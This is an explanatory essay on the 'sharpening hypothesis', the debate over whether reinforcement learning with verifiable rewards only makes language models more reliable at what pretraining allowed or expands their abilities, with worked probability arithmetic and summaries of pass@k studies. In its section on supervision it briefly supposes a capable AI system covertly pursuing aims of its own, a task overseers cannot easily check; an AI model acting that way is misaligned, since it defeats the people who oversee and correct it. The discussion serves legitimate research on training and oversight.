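# What the sharpening hypothesis implies for superhuman AI and its supervision

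## What the sharpening hypothesis claims

The sharpening hypothesis holds that reinforcement learning makes a language model more reliable at what its earlier training had already made possible, and adds little that is new. The name refers to a probability distribution becoming more peaked. In this picture, the model could already produce the right answer occasionally, and after reinforcement learning it produces that answer most of the time. The idea became prominent through a study from Tsinghua University, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025).

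The rival view, the expansion reading, is that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that were previously beyond its ability. Both sides agree that the training raises scores, often by a lot, but they disagree about where the gain comes from.

### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, it receives huge amounts of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough training, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including one that opens with a mathematics problem. It writes by drawing one token at a time from its probabilities, so its attempts at the same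 problem differ.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains such a model on problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, say eight. The program, or checker, gives an attempt a 1 if its final answer matches the known one or its code passes the unit tests, and a 0 otherwise. GRPO, a widely used recipe that Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) analyse in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failures less likely.

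The hypothesis is plausible because training never shows the model a solution and can only reinforce what the model happens to write. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round. A solution that the model finds 2% of the time appears in about 15% of groups of eight, so training will soon reinforce it. A solution with a one-in-a-billion chance will, in practice, never appear. However, practice on other problems could still improve those odds, and the expansion reading depends on that.

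The base model of a reinforcement learning run is the model the run starts from. In the simplest case, it has only learned to predict text, but many runs start from a model that has had further training. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examines twenty released models that all began as "thinking" models, which already wrote out long chains of reasoning. A finding that reinforcement learning added nothing to its base model therefore applies to that starting point, including any further training it had already received.

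### Pass@k and the crossing curves

Most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. It fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k on a benchmark is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems. Pass@1 is the ordinary score. Pass@k for a large k gauges how many of the problems the model can solve at all, given many attempts.

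The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B, and a base model solves each 2% of the time. After training, the model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model does much better than the base model. But its curve never rises above 50%, because it fails on B however many attempts it gets. The base model's curve keeps climbing and passes the trained model's at about 35 attempts.

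A procedure that rewards only success can drive B to zero because the same parameters serve both problems. If one approach solves A and another solves B, rewarding the first makes the second rarer everywhere, and an approach that began at 2% needs only a small drop to reach zero. Real models show the same pattern, usually less starkly. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model on a family of puzzles called leg_counting, before and after a long reinforcement learning run. With one attempt, the trained model solved 28% and the base model 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved only 30% and the base model 40%.

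The trained model is still the better choice when only one attempt is allowed. The crossing and the hypothesis both concern which problems a model can solve given many attempts.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

Defenders of the sharpening hypothesis use the name for at least three different claims, and evidence for one can be no evidence for another.

The in-principle version is that training yields only outputs the base model could already have produced. This is true but rules nothing out. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model's final step gives every token some positive probability, so every finite text that the sampling rules permit has some chance of appearing, including a proof of an unproved theorem. Yue and colleagues likewise concede that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary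 of 100,000 tokens, the chance of producing one particular 1,000-token solution that way is one in 10^5000.

The practical version of the hypothesis is that a trained model solves no problem that its base model could not solve in a practical number of attempts. Most of the dispute is about this version, which is worth testing because it could be false. The bluntest current wording, "RL sharpens. It does not expand," comes from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report on one trained checkpoint.

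Studies differ in how many attempts they give the base model. *What Broke & Why* stops at 64. Yang counts a problem as beyond the base model when it finishes eight attempts and gets all eight wrong, and Wu and colleagues go up to 16,384 on some tasks. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has under a 1% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries, and about a 64% chance in 1,024. If training then makes the model reliable at that problem, a study using eight attempts will nearly always count this as a new ability, while a study using 1,024 will usually count it as one the base model already had. In what follows, expansion means that a model gains the ability to solve problems its base model could not solve within any practical number of attempts. Some cases remain unclear under this definition, and which ones they are will change as computing gets cheaper.

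The reweighting version concerns methods instead of answers. It holds that the model learned its procedures in pretraining (checking a result, backing out of a dead end, splitting a problem into parts) and that reinforcement learning only changes how often and when it uses them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents something close to this as the general consensus: the training can "expose" or "amplify" such habits where the base model already has them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the idea with hybrids in which the base model wrote the text and signals from the trained model determined when to steer it towards one of a handful of reasoning behaviours. On mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap between base and trained model when the trained model had used reinforcement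 learning, but only 11% when it had learned by copying a stronger model's worked solutions. The reweighting version therefore accounts for most of the gain from reinforcement learning on those tests, but leaves about a quarter unexplained.

The reweighting version does not imply the practical one, because reweighting alone can let a model solve problems it almost never solved before. Suppose a solution needs twenty correct decisions in a row, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the chain about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each decision to 95%, without adding any new procedure, the model will complete the chain 36% of the time. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a modest case of this in a model that had to look up one fact in order to search for the next. Reinforcement learning enlarged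 the set of questions the model could answer, and the paper attributes the gain to reweighting. On plain mathematics, training the model to use tools did not enlarge the set of problems it could solve.

"Sharpening" also has a narrower sense, which causes some confusion. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the word for any process that tilts a model towards the responses the model itself rates most highly, without a checker. If a wrong answer is twenty times as likely as the right one, this kind of sharpening widens the gap. Raising all the probabilities to the fourth power, a common method, makes the wrong answer 160,000 times as likely as the right one. A checker can pick out the right answer and reinforce it even when it is unlikely.

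Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that narrow sharpening of a base model did no better on competition mathematics than always taking the most likely token. When they let the model trained with reinforcement learning choose the token wherever its most likely token differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions, they recovered about 90% of the gain from that training. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, likewise found that training on a task reward beat narrow sharpening on hard mathematics. These results count against the narrow claim but not the practical version, because using a checker can work better than relying on the model's own probabilities and still find only answers that were already within the model's reach.

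### The expansion reading

Defenders of expansion can accept nearly everything above about how the training works, but they point out that it runs for many rounds. Once a model has mastered easy problems, it may succeed once in fifty attempts at problems that were hopeless at the start, which is often enough for the next round to reinforce those successes. After enough rounds, the model could end up a long way from where it began, even though each step reinforced only what was within reach at the time.

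Whether this happens seems to depend on how hard the problems are. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic puzzles, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. On puzzles of the length seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged, which is sharpening. On longer puzzles, pass@128 rose as well, but only when the training problems were slightly harder than those the model could already solve. Problems that were much too hard gave the algorithm nothing to reinforce. Zhang, Neubig and Yue think the two camps have largely been studying problems of different difficulty.

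*KARL* (2026), which studies agents trained to search for information, describes a test of the hypothesis. If training only sharpens, the score for one attempt should rise while the best score among many attempts stays the same. If training teaches something new, both should rise. The paper's trained model did better in two attempts than the base model did in sixteen. This suggests that training taught the model something new, but sixteen attempts is not many, and the result doesn't show how well the base model would do with a thousand.

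A falling pass@k at large k doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems across training runs and found that some problems the model had initially failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable. If a model learns to solve one new problem but loses the ability to solve two others, its pass@k falls even though it learned something.

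Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned, through reinforcement learning, to handle chains of three to five parts. This could count as a new ability or an extension of an old one. A model that knew the separate skills but had seen no examples of combining them did not improve at all. The paper notes that its result is in tension with earlier work, in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had.

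### A bound set by pretraining is not a bound at human level

Even if the practical version is right and pretraining fixes what reinforcement learning can reach, it doesn't follow that the model can't exceed people. That is a separate claim, and there are good reasons to doubt it, even though people wrote most of the pretraining text.

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) gives the example of a web page listing products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the page only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts the factors has to factorise the product. Prediction can therefore require more than human ability, though commenters fairly objected that this doesn't show how far a given network will get with the task.

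Chess also provides a direct demonstration. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict moves in games between weak players. Models that had seen only players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at around 1500 when they nearly always chose the move they considered most likely. Weak players blunder in different ways, so choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote and the blunders cancel out. This is sharpening in the narrow sense, and it made these models stronger than the players they had learned from. However, a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways a model can surpass its sources: drawing on whichever source knows the subject at hand, and combining facts that no single source had together.

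### The two questions

The first question is whether such a bound would stop AI from growing beyond human data, or at least make its growth easier to forecast. Mittal and colleagues raise the concern that if the gains are mostly sharpening, they should level off at a point set by the quality of the pretrained model. But developers keep making better pretrained models, which raises that point. If it rises predictably, forecasters might be able to use measurements of pretraining to predict what the finished systems will be able to do.

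The second question, about trust, depends on the difference between checkable and hard-to-supervise tasks. A checkable task is one whose result an automatic checker can score reliably, such as writing a function that must pass thorough unit tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines a hard-to-supervise task as one that lacks clear criteria and whose results humans judge in systematically flawed ways. Its main example is estimating, from a large body of experiments, how likely it is that a new AI system is covertly pursuing aims of its own. There is no known correct answer to compare the estimate with, and the experts who review it may share the blind spots that produced it. Many tasks fall between these two kinds. For example, nobody can write down exact rules for spotting a bus in a photograph, but people judge the answer easily and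 accurately.

RLVR works only on checkable tasks, but much of the work people want to give very capable systems is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues, citing a 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, describe a hope that training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will carry over to the rest. If that training only sharpens existing abilities, a model's skill and honesty in hard-to-supervise work would have to come largely from pretraining. If it expands them, the model may acquire abilities and habits in such work that nobody put into it and nobody can check. The second question is what each possibility implies for relying on such work.

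## What a bound set by pretraining would cap, in theory

Many reinforcement learning recipes maximise reward minus a penalty that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the base model's. This problem has an exact solution, which makes it possible to calculate how tightly the base model constrains the trained one.

Take one problem. Let π_base(y) be the probability that the base model writes response y, π(y) the trained model's probability of writing it, and r(y) the reward. The training tries to maximise

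average reward − β × KL(π, π_base).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the trained model's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities diverge. β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

At the best trade-off, shifting a sliver of probability from one response to another can't improve the total. The quantity r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_base(y)) must therefore be the same for every response, and solving for π(y) gives the form that *Self-Improvement in Language Models* states:

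π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each response by exp(r(y)/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the checker gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, every correct response gets a multiplier of exp(1/β) and every wrong one gets a multiplier of 1. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) therefore rise by a factor of exp(1/β).

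That factor grows quickly as β shrinks. At β = 0.05 it is exp(20), or about 485 million. If the base model gives an answer once in a million attempts, the odds of that answer rise from about 1:1,000,000 to about 485:1, a probability of 99.8%.

| β | Odds of a correct answer multiply by | A one-in-a-million answer becomes | A one-in-a-trillion answer becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 in a million | 3 in a trillion |
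| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 2 in 100 million |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | 0.05% |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10^21 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Some recipes drop the penalty. Wu and colleagues show that in this limit, the ideal trained model gives only correct responses, in the same proportions as the base model gave them. The base model therefore still bounds the trained model in principle, by setting the relative probabilities of correct responses, but this bound excludes almost nothing.

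The formula also implies that ideal reweighting never lowers pass@k, for any k, as Wu and colleagues prove in the revised version of their paper. If the chance of success on each attempt goes up for every problem, the chance of at least one success in k attempts can't go down. The crossing curves that made the sharpening hypothesis famous must therefore come from the ways real training falls short of the ideal, not from the penalised objective itself.

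### Training has to find an answer before it can reward it

Training falls short of the formula's optimum mainly because of limited exploration, since the algorithm has to find that optimum by sampling responses and scoring them. Suppose a run samples eight responses to a problem on each of 100 passes, 800 in all. If each response has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, there is a 0.08% chance that a correct answer turns up at all. If none does, the problem contributes nothing to the training, even though the optimal model would solve it 99.8% of the time.

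With the same 800 attempts, a one-in-a-thousand answer has a 55% chance of appearing, and a one-in-a-hundred answer is almost certain to appear. The practical limit is therefore a probability of roughly one divided by the number of attempts. At least in this simple picture, a developer who makes a thousand times as many attempts can reach answers a thousand times as rare.

This also means thousands of failures don't show that a problem is beyond the reach of reweighting, though they are good evidence that it is hard for the base model. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700 (at 95% confidence). Ideal reweighting at β = 0.1 would raise that rate to 89%.

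### Long tasks

The analysis so far treats a response as a single item with a single probability, but most interesting tasks are chains of steps, which behave differently.

In the earlier example, a base model gets each step of a twenty-step chain right half the time, so it completes the chain about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, the model completes the chain 82% of the time. The training has only sharpened steps the model could already do, but the improvement on the whole task looks like a new ability.

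Training can also start with shorter tasks, so it doesn't have to wait for that million-to-one success. The model completes a three-step task made of the same steps one time in eight, so most groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. Training on those successes improves the individual steps, which makes longer tasks feasible.

Because of this, an experiment's result can depend on how many questions the experimenter puts in each problem. Suppose a base model adds two five-digit numbers correctly 35% of the time and a trained model does so 99.98% of the time. On single sums, the base model's pass@k reaches 99.98% at about 20 attempts, which looks like sharpening. If each problem instead contains ten sums and all ten answers must be right, the trained model still succeeds 99.8% of the time, but the base model succeeds about once in 36,000 attempts and would need about 225,000 attempts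 to match it. Researchers with a budget of 1,000 attempts per problem would call the first result sharpening and would probably call the second expansion, although the change in the model is the same.

If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, the longest chain it completes at least half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at a 99% success rate and about 690 at 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes this chain roughly ten times as long.

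The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the task. Real models sometimes correct their mistakes, which raises the success rate, but real tasks sometimes contain one step that is much harder than the rest, which can lower it far more. If nineteen steps succeed 99.9% of the time and the twentieth succeeds once in a billion, the whole task succeeds about once in a billion, and improving the other nineteen barely helps. For this reason, sceptics of reinforcement learning expect the gains on multi-step tasks to stop at some limit, though they grant that the gains may be exponential. They point out that a model could do much longer tasks than its base model and still be unable to do anything remarkable.

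That point is fair for tasks that need a rare step, but much weaker for tasks that are hard mainly because they are long, which seems to include much of software engineering and formal proof.

### Learning without a checker, and why coverage matters

Each verdict from a checker can give the algorithm information about the problem that the model's own probabilities did not contain. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* studies the harder case, in which a model can learn only from its own judgement.

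The paper treats self-improvement as a problem of computation, because the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that a model can't create information by reworking its own outputs. A model may contain an answer in a form that takes a lot of computation to extract. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every prompt.

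Greedy decoding, the usual shortcut for finding a model's most likely response, takes the most likely token at each step and can miss that response. Suppose a model starts its response with the token A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete response that starts with A has a probability of 6%. After B, it always continues the same way, so that one response has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding picks A and ends up with a 6% response. It is guaranteed to find the most likely response only when that response has a probability above 50%.

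Sharpening, as this paper defines it, moves the model towards its own top-rated response. The simplest method draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the one that the base model rates highest, and trains the model to imitate the responses it kept. If training succeeds, the model puts nearly all its probability on the top-rated response for nearly every prompt, so there is no need to draw N responses each time.

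Coverage determines how large N has to be. If the top-rated response has a probability of one in a thousand, the method needs about a thousand draws to produce it, and at one in a billion the method is impractical. Coverage here concerns the response the model rates highest. With an outside checker, the probability of correct answers matters instead. The paper proves that this filter-and-imitate method is essentially the best possible within its framework when coverage is sufficient. It also proves that a reinforcement learning variant can avoid the coverage requirement through online exploration, in which the algorithm keeps drawing new responses from the model as it changes instead of relying on a fixed batch from the original.

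Even in a theory with no outside feedback, poor coverage is an obstacle for only some methods. With a checker, the case for a hard limit is weaker still, because the data-processing inequality no longer applies to the model alone.

The hidden knowledge may not be worth extracting. The paper compared greedy decoding with picking the most probable of 50 sampled responses, using seven models and six sets of tasks. Picking the most probable response gave higher accuracy in 24 of the 42 combinations of model and task set, and lower accuracy in 18. A model's confidence is therefore some guide to correctness, but an unreliable one.

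### The theorems behind the leash

Wu and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to derive a bound. An earlier version of their paper, whose title had no question mark, includes a support preservation theorem. A model's support is the set of correct responses to which it gives more than zero probability. The theorem states that if training learns only from the model's own samples, the trained model's support can't extend beyond the base model's. The model never samples a response with zero probability, so that response never receives a reward.

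The reasoning requires the base model to assign exactly zero probability to some correct responses, and language models don't do that. Without exact zeros, pass@k approaches 100% for both models as k grows. Wu and colleagues' corollary, that the trained model's limiting pass@k can't exceed the base model's, then holds trivially because both limits are 100%.

To get a claim with more bite, they count a response as reachable only if its probability exceeds a small threshold, such as one in 10,000. They then prove a limit on how much probability a single update can give to a response below the threshold:

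new probability ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × exp(1/β) × (τ + √(2δ)).

γ is the share of the update that goes to deliberate exploration, τ is the cut-off for counting a response as rare, and δ is a cap on how far the model has already moved from the base, measured by KL divergence. (The paper writes β for what is 1/β here.) If γ, τ and δ are small and the penalty is strong, the right-hand side is small, and rare responses stay rare. The earlier version concludes from this that reinforcement learning tends to sharpen what is already likely.

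The conclusion may be true, but the inequality gives it little support. A probability can never exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out when the right-hand side is 1 or more, which happens once δ reaches 0.5. Raising the success rate on a problem from 2% to 30% requires a δ of more than 0.5. With a weak penalty, the bound becomes uninformative at even smaller values of δ. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is 485 million, so the right-hand side exceeds 1 unless τ + √(2δ) is below about two billionths. In effect, the theorem covers one update to a model that is still very close to its base, while a long run consists of thousands of updates, most of which start farther from the base.

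The earlier version also claims that reinforcement learning always reduces entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different responses. The revised version contains a counterexample. If a model gives one wrong answer a 90% probability and one right answer 10%, multiplying the odds of the right answer by nine makes the two equally likely, which raises entropy. Multiplying the odds by nine again brings the right answer to 90%, which lowers entropy. Reweighting raises entropy on problems the model mostly gets wrong and lowers it on problems it mostly gets right.

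The revised theory is more favorable to the expansion reading. It shows that ideal reweighting never lowers pass@k, and that reweighting can lift a correct answer from below the threshold to above it. The paper's case for a bound set by pretraining now rests on what Wu and colleagues measured in trained models, which is a better basis for it.

The main simplification in both versions is that their reweighting formulas handle each problem separately, as if training could change the probabilities for one problem without affecting any other. A real model uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning to solve one can raise its chance of solving another on which it had never succeeded, which the formulas don't allow for. It can also lower the chance of solving other problems, which is how a model loses abilities that ideal reweighting would have preserved.

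### The network and the algorithm it has learned

Readers of the paper by Yue and colleagues have argued over a subtler version of the bound that doesn't depend on any response having zero probability. This version distinguishes the network from the algorithm it has learned.

Suppose pretraining has turned a network into a calculator. Given "2 + 2 =", it assigns every token some probability, including a tiny one to the word "duck". But nothing in its learned procedure for addition leads to "duck", so the word could only come out by chance. Similarly, someone could force a present-day model to write out, token by token, a proof from the year 3000 that settles P versus NP. The network can produce that sequence, but on this view the model's own reasoning would never have led to it.

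If that is right, pass@k measures different things at small and large k. Up to some number of attempts, the rare successes come from unusual but genuine lines of reasoning, which training can reinforce. Any further successes are noise. Because reinforcement learning adjusts only the settings of an algorithm fixed in pretraining, its gains should stop at the best that algorithm can do, well short of what the positive probabilities seem to allow. Defenders of this view add that reinforcement learning works on pretrained language models and fails on randomly initialised ones because the pretrained algorithm supplies good guesses. On a problem the algorithm can't handle, the training should be about as useless as it is on a random network.

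The reply is that training changes the algorithm. Reinforcing a successful response strengthens the internal computation that produced it, and the next round starts from the altered model. Over many rounds, the model could come to perform computations that the original algorithm was very unlikely to perform.

Repetition alone supports the reply less than it might seem to. Repeated rounds can greatly raise the odds of a correct answer, but they still only reweight the base model and keep its original proportions among correct answers. Suppose each round applies the penalised optimum again and measures the penalty from the current model. Each round then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), so n rounds multiply them by exp(n/β). Twenty rounds at β = 1 therefore give the same result as one round at β = 0.05.

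Sharing parameters between problems could take a model further. If strengthening a computation on one problem makes the model better at another that it had never solved, it starts to succeed on the second problem, and training on those successes changes it again. The two camps disagree about how much of this transfer happens and whether it builds procedures the base model lacked. The calculator example doesn't help much here, because it describes a network with fixed parameters. But the fact that each update changes the parameters doesn't show that the changes add up to anything new. Neither camp offers a way to measure the difference between adjusting an algorithm and rewriting it.

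People also disagree about how much a fixed repertoire would be worth. Those who expect the gains to top out tend to expect an unimpressive ceiling. Their opponents answer that it is a large gain if a model can do every time what it used to do once in a very large number of attempts. The second view is stronger for long tasks, at least those that break down into familiar steps, because even a small chance of error at each step makes a long task likely to fail.

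### Why the ceiling need not be human

A bound set by pretraining would cap a model at human ability only if the pretrained model's repertoire contained nothing beyond that level. People usually defend this assumption by arguing that the model was trained on human writing, so it can at most match the best people it learned from, and anything above that would have to come from long reinforcement learning.

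But predicting what people write is a different task from writing it. The training text comes from a huge number of authors, so a model has to predict a cardiologist in one document and a tax lawyer in the next, and work out from a few lines who is writing and what they are likely to know. None of the authors had to do that. Even a single document can be harder to predict than to write, as in Yudkowsky's example of the page of factorised numbers. If predicting people well takes more ability than any of them has, reinforcement learning may not need to teach a model anything new to produce superhuman work. It might only need to get the model to use everything it has learned when it writes.

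The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the network predicts every kind of text well. Pretraining rewards average accuracy over all text, and a network has limited capacity. Lists of large numbers with their prime factors make up a tiny share of what people write, so a network that never learns to factorise large numbers loses almost no average accuracy and can use its capacity elsewhere. The argument shows that pretraining has no built-in stopping point at the human level, but not that any particular model has passed that level, or in which subjects.

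Another difficulty is that an excellent predictor also reproduces mistakes. Asked to continue a mediocre essay, it should write more of a mediocre essay. Any greater ability it has doesn't show until something selects for good answers over typical ones. According to the sharpening hypothesis, reinforcement learning does this selecting. The hypothesis therefore can't easily be used to argue that models are limited to human ability, unless the base model contains nothing superhuman to select.

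Suppose every step the model can take is one that a competent person could take as well. The model could still outperform people on whole tasks. If a person gets each step right 99% of the time and a model 99.9%, then on a task of 500 steps where any error means failure, the person succeeds 0.7% of the time and the model 61%. Both could improve their odds by checking their work. The model could also make more attempts than most people would. If a problem calls for an idea the model has only once in a thousand attempts, and a reliable checker can pick out the success, 4,600 attempts give it a 99% chance of solving the problem.

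A bound set by pretraining would cap only tasks that depend on a step the base model almost never takes, and only when that step doesn't break down into more likely parts and practice on easier problems doesn't make it more likely. Some human discoveries may well have involved such steps. A model under this bound could be far ahead of people on long, exacting work and still fall behind them when a problem needs one very unusual idea.

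## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning stays within the base model's reach

Theory does not settle the practical version of the hypothesis, because nobody can calculate in advance how much training on one problem helps a model with another. The simplest experiments take a finished model and the base model it was trained from, give both many attempts at the same problems, and compare which ones each can solve.

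### The crossing curves and lucky answers

Yue and colleagues ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, all of which had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Each model got 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart.

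Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved, since averages can hide this. On the 30-problem AIME 2024 contest, a base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had solved all but one of those.

They also followed a single run, in which they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

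| Training step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By step 150, pass@1 (the single-attempt score) on new problems had more than doubled, while pass@256 had barely changed. The choice of algorithm made little difference to pass@256 on the new problems, which ranged from 67.0% to 69.7% across six algorithms. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones, and pass@256 on the new ones fell by more than 4 points. The model seems to have overfitted a small set of training problems. The first 150 steps are therefore probably better evidence about reinforcement learning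 itself, and over those steps the number of problems the model could solve stayed about the same.

Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the worked solutions of a much stronger model, a method called distillation. Its curve lay well above the base model's throughout, so a network of that size could learn to solve more of the problems than it had through reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

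Pass@k also rewards luck, though. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right answer at least once with a probability of 64%. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this flatters base models, which often reach right answers through faulty reasoning. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-pass@K, under which an attempt succeeds only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.)

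They applied it to a 32-billion-parameter base model and its trained version, which Yue and colleagues had also tested. When only final answers were graded, the base model again caught up. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead through 1,024 attempts on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Its lead was clearer on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The lead was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, where the base model soon found sound solutions, and absent on Minerva.

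Because people can't read that many solutions, Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter language model judge the reasoning in each one several times. They checked some of the hardest cases by hand and tried three rules for combining the verdicts. If the judge rates well-organised writing more highly, it could still give the trained model an unfair advantage.

Luck can't explain every crossing, because Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on programming problems, where a program almost never passes a thorough set of unit tests by accident. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest math problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. By contrast, Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, a 2025 training recipe whose developers reported higher pass@k than the base model for k up to 1,024, with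 a persistent lead on a recent set of programming problems. The result therefore seems to vary with the recipe and the problems, even where guessing plays no part.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only correct final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 80% of the time, and the other half use flawed reasoning and reach it 20% of the time. Then 80% of the rewarded attempts contain sound reasoning, and training on them makes sound reasoning more common. But the other 20% are rewarded despite their flawed reasoning. In their training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, and a substantial fraction of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

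### Finishing, reliability and reach

A higher pass@1 can also come from something more mundane than better reasoning. Models write under a token budget, and an attempt that runs out of tokens before it gives an answer scores zero. In October 2026, Yang separated this effect from the rest for twenty pairs of models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on physics and mathematics. The method splits each change exactly:

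change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach.

Finishing is the gain from answering within the budget more often, and reliability is the gain from getting more of the finished attempts right. Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Finishing accounts for 18 of the 24 points gained, because the trained model finishes an extra 30% of all attempts and gets 60% of those right. Reliability accounts for the other 6, because accuracy rises by 10 percentage points on the 60% of attempts that the base model already finished.

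Reach is the trained model's score on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the base model's score on problems where the trained model failed in the same way. The subtraction is needed because either model can miss eight times in a row on a problem it sometimes solves.

When answers were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing within the limit. Most of that gain did not reflect new knowledge. On problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens, the base model scored 44% at that limit and 80% when Yang allowed it 64,000 tokens, above the trained model's 68% at 4,000. On problems where training had helped at 8,000 tokens, the longer limit raised the base model's score from 38% to 59%, close to the trained model's 65%.

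Sixteen of the twenty recipes used training budgets long enough for the base model to finish at least 93% of its physics attempts. These sixteen gained an average of 3.2 points on physics from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. Physics made up at most about 1% of the training data for nearly all the recipes with a stated data mix, so small gains there are unsurprising. Reach was tiny even on competition mathematics, which all twenty recipes included in training. No recipe's reach exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any set of problems.

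Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, so Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Yang gave the base model 56 more attempts at each of 121 problems, and it solved 87. Yang then generated fresh answers from both models for the 34 it still hadn't solved, and 22 were no longer solved only by the trained model. Nine more differed only in the form of the answer, such as giving an option letter, which left three. For the remaining 23 of the 144, Yang read the existing answers without giving the base model more attempts, and found two that only the trained model had solved. This left 5 of the 144 problems, or 3.5%, that only the trained model had solved.

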